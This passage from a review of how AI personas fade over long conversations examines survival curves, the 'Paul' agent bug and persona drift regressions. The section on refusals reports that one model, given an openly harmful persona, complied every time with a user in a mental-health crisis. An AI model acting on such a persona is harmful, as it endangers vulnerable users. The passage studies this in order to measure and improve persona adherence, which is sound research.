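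Gradual fading can look abrupt when the model has only two choices. If it keeps the money at turn 9 and donates it at turn 10, its probability of keeping the money may have fallen only from 55% to 45%. Researchers can check by sampling the reply 20 or 30 times at each turn. A slow fall in the share of selfish replies would mean that the profile was fading gradually.

### Survival curves

Survival analysis, a method from medical statistics, records when each conversation first fails. The hazard h at a given turn is the chance of failing there for a conversation that has held so far, and the share still holding after t turns is

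S(t) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₜ)

If failure means falling below half of the starting gap from the default assistant, gradual erosion can produce an abrupt survival curve. Conversations that all lose 5% of their remaining gap per turn fail together at turn 14, so the curve drops all at once. Sudden drops produce a smooth curve if they happen at scattered times.

To test the claim about distance, a researcher would draw separate survival curves for near and distant profiles. If each turn carried a 2% risk of failure for near profiles and 5% for distant ones, 82% and 60% would survive 10 turns. A study would need about 70 conversations at each distance to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A profile should count as failed when its gap from the default assistant shrinks to a set share of its starting gap, because a distant profile would have to move further than a near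 one to reach a fixed score. The method also has to allow for recovery, since Lu and colleagues saw some writing conversations start away from the default assistant and move back towards it.

*Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025), one of two studies that have applied the method to related failures, recorded when models first gave an inconsistent answer under adversarial questioning. It found that the risk varied from turn to turn. Abrupt jumps in the conversation often led to failure, while gradual changes of topic were associated with fewer failures. In most of the conversations that failed, a simple monitor gave warning several turns ahead, so a failure that looks sudden may still be partly predictable.

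In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), agents under various personas chose each minute whether to wait or to eat. GPT-4o-mini's hazard, the chance of eating in a given minute if it had not yet eaten, stayed low and nearly flat. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B gave in mostly during the first two or three minutes, especially when they played a child or someone with a craving. Llama 3.1 8B's hazard peaked early and again in minutes 14 to 19. An average over these models would have hidden these three patterns. A model that eats at once while playing a hungry child may be playing the part well, so eating doesn't necessarily show that a model has lost its persona.

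### Clues in the ADHD ratings

Published tables rarely include individual trajectories, but they often include the spread of scores. In Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues' workday conversations, the standard deviation for the high ADHD profile rose from 2.49 points at turn 6 to 3.87 at turn 18. The spread would have stayed the same if all conversations had lost the same number of points, and it would have shrunk if all had lost the same proportion.

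The growing spread is weak evidence that some conversations faded more than others. One reason is that the seven models faded at different rates. Judging by the model averages in the paper's appendix, differences between models account for more than half of the variance at turn 18. The spread also grew within each model, from about 1.7 points to 2.6 on average. However, the raters agreed less as the conversations went on (0.83 at turn 6, 0.69 at turn 18), and that alone could add some spread.

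The same numbers give some evidence against complete switches. GPT 5.1's high profile fell furthest, from 17.5 to 12.0, while its unprofiled narrator ended at 1.65. If the whole fall came from conversations switching to that narrator, about 35% of them would have switched and the standard deviation would be about 7.5 points, but it was 2.7. A sudden drop would look smaller if raters averaged over everything written so far, as the January paper's account allows. The standard deviation would then be about 5 points if the drops came soon after turn 6, but it could be much lower if they came later and simultaneously.

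*Prompting Against Persona Drift* offers a better clue, because its raters saw only the latest four messages. When short reminders came only after drift, the median conversation received all five possible reminders. So in at least half of the conversations, the rating had already moved past the threshold of about 4.3 points by the second block, before any reminder.

The average fell by about 8 points over the same interval, from about 27. If complete collapses had caused this drop, about 30% of the conversations would have collapsed while the rest held steady, and far fewer than half would have triggered a reminder. Noise surely triggered some reminders, since ratings vary from block to block, but the early loss still seems to have been partial in many conversations.

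The later decline doesn't fit a constant hazard either. Without reminders, the average fell by about 29% between the first two blocks, 12% over the next interval and about 24% over the last. These percentages come from a fitted line and ignore the missing baseline. A line with a bend at the second block fitted much better than a straight one, but the researchers chose that position because reminders could first have an effect after it. They didn't find the change point from the data.

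### An agent that stopped being Paul

The clearest sudden change occurred in February 2026 in a deployed assistant called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5. The assistant had gone through a series of "heartbeats", automated messages that prompt an agent to check whether it has anything to do. When its user then greeted it on the chat service Discord, it replied as if Paul were someone else and claimed it had no way to message the user there. David Fraile Navarro investigated the incident in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*.

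He first guessed that the persona had eroded, gradually displaced by the repeated heartbeats. He rebuilt the conversation with the persona in the system prompt on every turn, and the agent never failed in 46 tests, including a word-for-word replay of the incident.

The cause was a software bug, which added the persona to the system prompt when a session began but left it out whenever the session resumed. In a two-turn check, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters to 27,478, while the 21 messages of conversation history remained. From the second turn on, the history still showed the model as Paul, but the system prompt no longer mentioned him.

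Fraile Navarro then reproduced the fault. One group of sessions received the persona on every turn and another only on the first. Each session received the original greeting after 1, 3, 7 or 15 heartbeat exchanges. A session failed if the agent leaked the heartbeat's standard acknowledgement, didn't recognise the Discord channel or treated Paul as another person.

| Heartbeat exchanges before the greeting | Failures with the persona on every turn | Failures with the persona on the first turn only |
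|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 5 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | 0 of 5 | 10 of 10 |
| 7 | 0 of 5 | 7 of 10 |
| 15 | 0 of 5 | 10 of 10 |
| Total | 0 of 20 | 37 of 40 |

The left-hand group is directly relevant to the opening example. Its 20 sessions contained 130 heartbeat exchanges and no lasting failures. If each exchange had a 5% chance of causing a lasting failure, the probability of seeing none would be about 0.1%. Any constant risk above about 2.3% per exchange is unlikely. This persona held up well with its instruction in place, at least against short automated messages.

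The right-hand group is weaker evidence about accumulation than it seems, because every session had already failed after one heartbeat and 14 more could not raise the rate. The additional heartbeats did change how the agents failed. Half of them replied with only the acknowledgement after one heartbeat, but none did after 15, when they were more likely to explain that the message was meant for Paul.

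Losing the instruction didn't always end the persona. When a conversation with a person, full of references to Paul, replaced the automated heartbeats, none of 20 agents treated Paul as someone else. The history could sustain the persona for a while, which fits the idea that in-character text helps preserve a profile. But the heartbeats also said almost nothing about who Paul was, so the experiment can't show whether the persona lasted because the agents were talking with a person or because the conversation kept referring to Paul.

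Restoring the persona to the system prompt reversed the change in all 10 sessions of one test. In another test, the persona was removed from five conversations and then restored, and the agent went back to speaking as Paul in all five. In the incident itself, the agent seemed to recover after the user simply contradicted it, but the same correction brought back ordinary conversation in only 13 of the 37 failed sessions.

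Even then the recovery was mostly superficial. When Fraile Navarro asked 18 apparently recovered agents, "who am I talking to right now?", only one answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that still had the instruction. He adopted this way of counting after coders disagreed about mixed answers, but the original rules gave similar results (0 of 18 and 15 of 17). In a separate test where the greeting didn't mention Paul's name, all 10 agents without the persona instruction replied normally and called themselves Claude when asked.

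The return to the default was abrupt because the software removed the instruction between one turn and the next. As with truncation, this loss doesn't count as erosion. Each session received its first test message only after the heartbeats, so a brief decline could have gone unseen. The study covers one model and one persona, Paul, at a fixed distance from the default, so it can't show whether a more distant persona would have reverted sooner.

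Some agents also gave mixed answers about their identity. The 17 agents with the instruction answered as Paul but mentioned the underlying model, and four of the 18 recovered agents said they were Claude and described Paul as a name or role.

### Whether drift levels off

Erosion might also slow down and stop. A profile that settles at 70% of its original strength could be good enough for many purposes. *Drift No More?*, by Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, argues that drift usually levels off in this way.

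Dongre and colleagues measured drift as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a test model's word probabilities and those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, which had the same conversation and the original goal in its context. The reference stands for a model that sticks to the goal, so a rising score would mean that the test model was moving away from GPT-4.1's behaviour, but not necessarily towards its own default.

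They describe the score D from one turn to the next as

D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + noise − effect of reminders

where g is a systematic push that depends on the current score. If g is negative at high scores and positive at low ones, it acts like a spring, and D hovers around the level where the push is zero. In an invented case with a resting level of 10 and a push that removes half of the distance each turn, a score of 18 would go to 14, then 12, then 11.

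In one eight-turn experiment, models had to rewrite a passage in three formal bullet points of limited length while the user kept asking for a chattier style and personal anecdotes. In the other, models played customers shopping or booking flights, each with a fixed goal and manner. The test models were two sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2 7B. The score did not grow without limit in either experiment, and in the customer conversations it stayed within a narrow band from the early turns to the late ones.

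To find the resting level, Dongre and colleagues fitted a line to the changes:

D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b × D(t)

A negative b means that high scores tend to be followed by a fall, which the paper takes as evidence of a restoring force. The resting level is −a/b. For Llama 3.1 70B without reminders, a was 15.5 and b was −1.05, which gives a resting level of 14.8.

But pure noise would also produce a slope near −1. If D is a fixed level L plus an unrelated random error each turn, an unusually high score will usually be followed by a lower one, even though nothing is pulling it down. The expected change is L − D(t), so b is exactly −1. The fitted slopes for GPT-4.1 and for Llama 70B, with and without reminders, lie between −0.96 and −1.25. For Llama 8B with reminders, the slope was −2.44. Taken literally, that means each deviation would change sign and grow by 44% on the next turn instead of settling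 down.

There is therefore better evidence for a stable level than for a force that maintains it. If a score is high in the first few turns and stays there, the model differed from the reference all along. For a profile, this would mean that the model mostly fell short of it from the start, with little erosion afterward.

Reminders helped on some measures. In the customer conversations, average divergence fell by 6% to 12%, and a judge model's ratings of how well the customers kept to their profile and goal rose from about 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5. But the fitted resting level fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 8B and rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for Llama 70B, although the paper describes the shift as consistently downward.

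In the ADHD conversations without reminders, adherence to the persona kept declining through all 28 messages. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* suggests that this doesn't contradict the earlier result, since the two studies measure different things. A shop assistant's questions may also keep reminding the customer of the goal, while a friend's questions about school never restate the student's symptoms.

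A plateau in average adherence can hide differences between conversations. Suppose the assistant eventually drops the profile entirely in 30% of conversations and keeps it fully in the rest. The average would settle at 70%, just as it would if adherence fell by 30% in every conversation and then held steady. Repeating the instruction on a schedule would suit a partial loss in every conversation, but if only 30% of conversations are affected, most of the reminders would go to conversations that didn't need them.

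### Which parts fade and which switch

The published evidence on style shows gradual average declines. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* tested sarcastic and cold personas over 100 turns. The table below shows how much their distance from the same model's default shrank between the early and late parts of the conversation. The last two columns are calculated from those distances.

| Model | Sarcastic: distance early and late | Cold: distance early and late | Sarcastic: fraction lost | Cold: fraction lost |
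|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78, 1.16 | 2.71, 1.96 | 58% | 28% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.84, 1.12 | 2.61, 2.12 | 61% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.80, 3.65 | 2.97, 2.51 | 4% | 15% |

Gemini's sarcastic persona started furthest from its default and faded the least. This suggests that distance alone doesn't determine how fast a profile fades, but the comparison is between different models, and Gemini may have a weaker tendency to avoid rudeness.

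The averages also combine topics in which sarcasm declined by different amounts. It fell by 1.55 points in conversations about finance, medicine and mental health, compared with 0.67 in entertainment. These figures are equally consistent with a gradual loss of sarcasm and a sudden loss when a user mentions an illness.

The evidence for gradual change is slightly better for trait strength, because the reminder counts suggest that traits partly weakened early in many ADHD conversations. Stated identity can switch within one exchange, but the only clear case involved a missing instruction. In *ContextEcho*, the assistant persona also drifted unevenly and had already shifted by the first measurement.

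Refusals look the most all-or-nothing, at least for a profile far enough from the default. The same governance study gave the three models an openly harmful persona and one message from a user in a mental-health crisis, 100 times per model. DeepSeek's service blocked every attempt, GPT-4o-mini refused or overrode the persona every time, and Gemini complied every time. But this result covers only first replies. Over long conversations, the fictional characters' refusal rates rose gradually on average, and nobody has shown whether the willingness to answer a particular request declines gradually or stops abruptly.

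None of these studies tests whether a profile's distance from the default affects how gradually or abruptly it fades. The governance data come closest to making such a test possible, with 100 conversations for each persona and model and a separate score for every reply. A researcher could plot each conversation and look for abrupt changes, but testing the effect of distance would also require a warm or formal persona answering the same messages.
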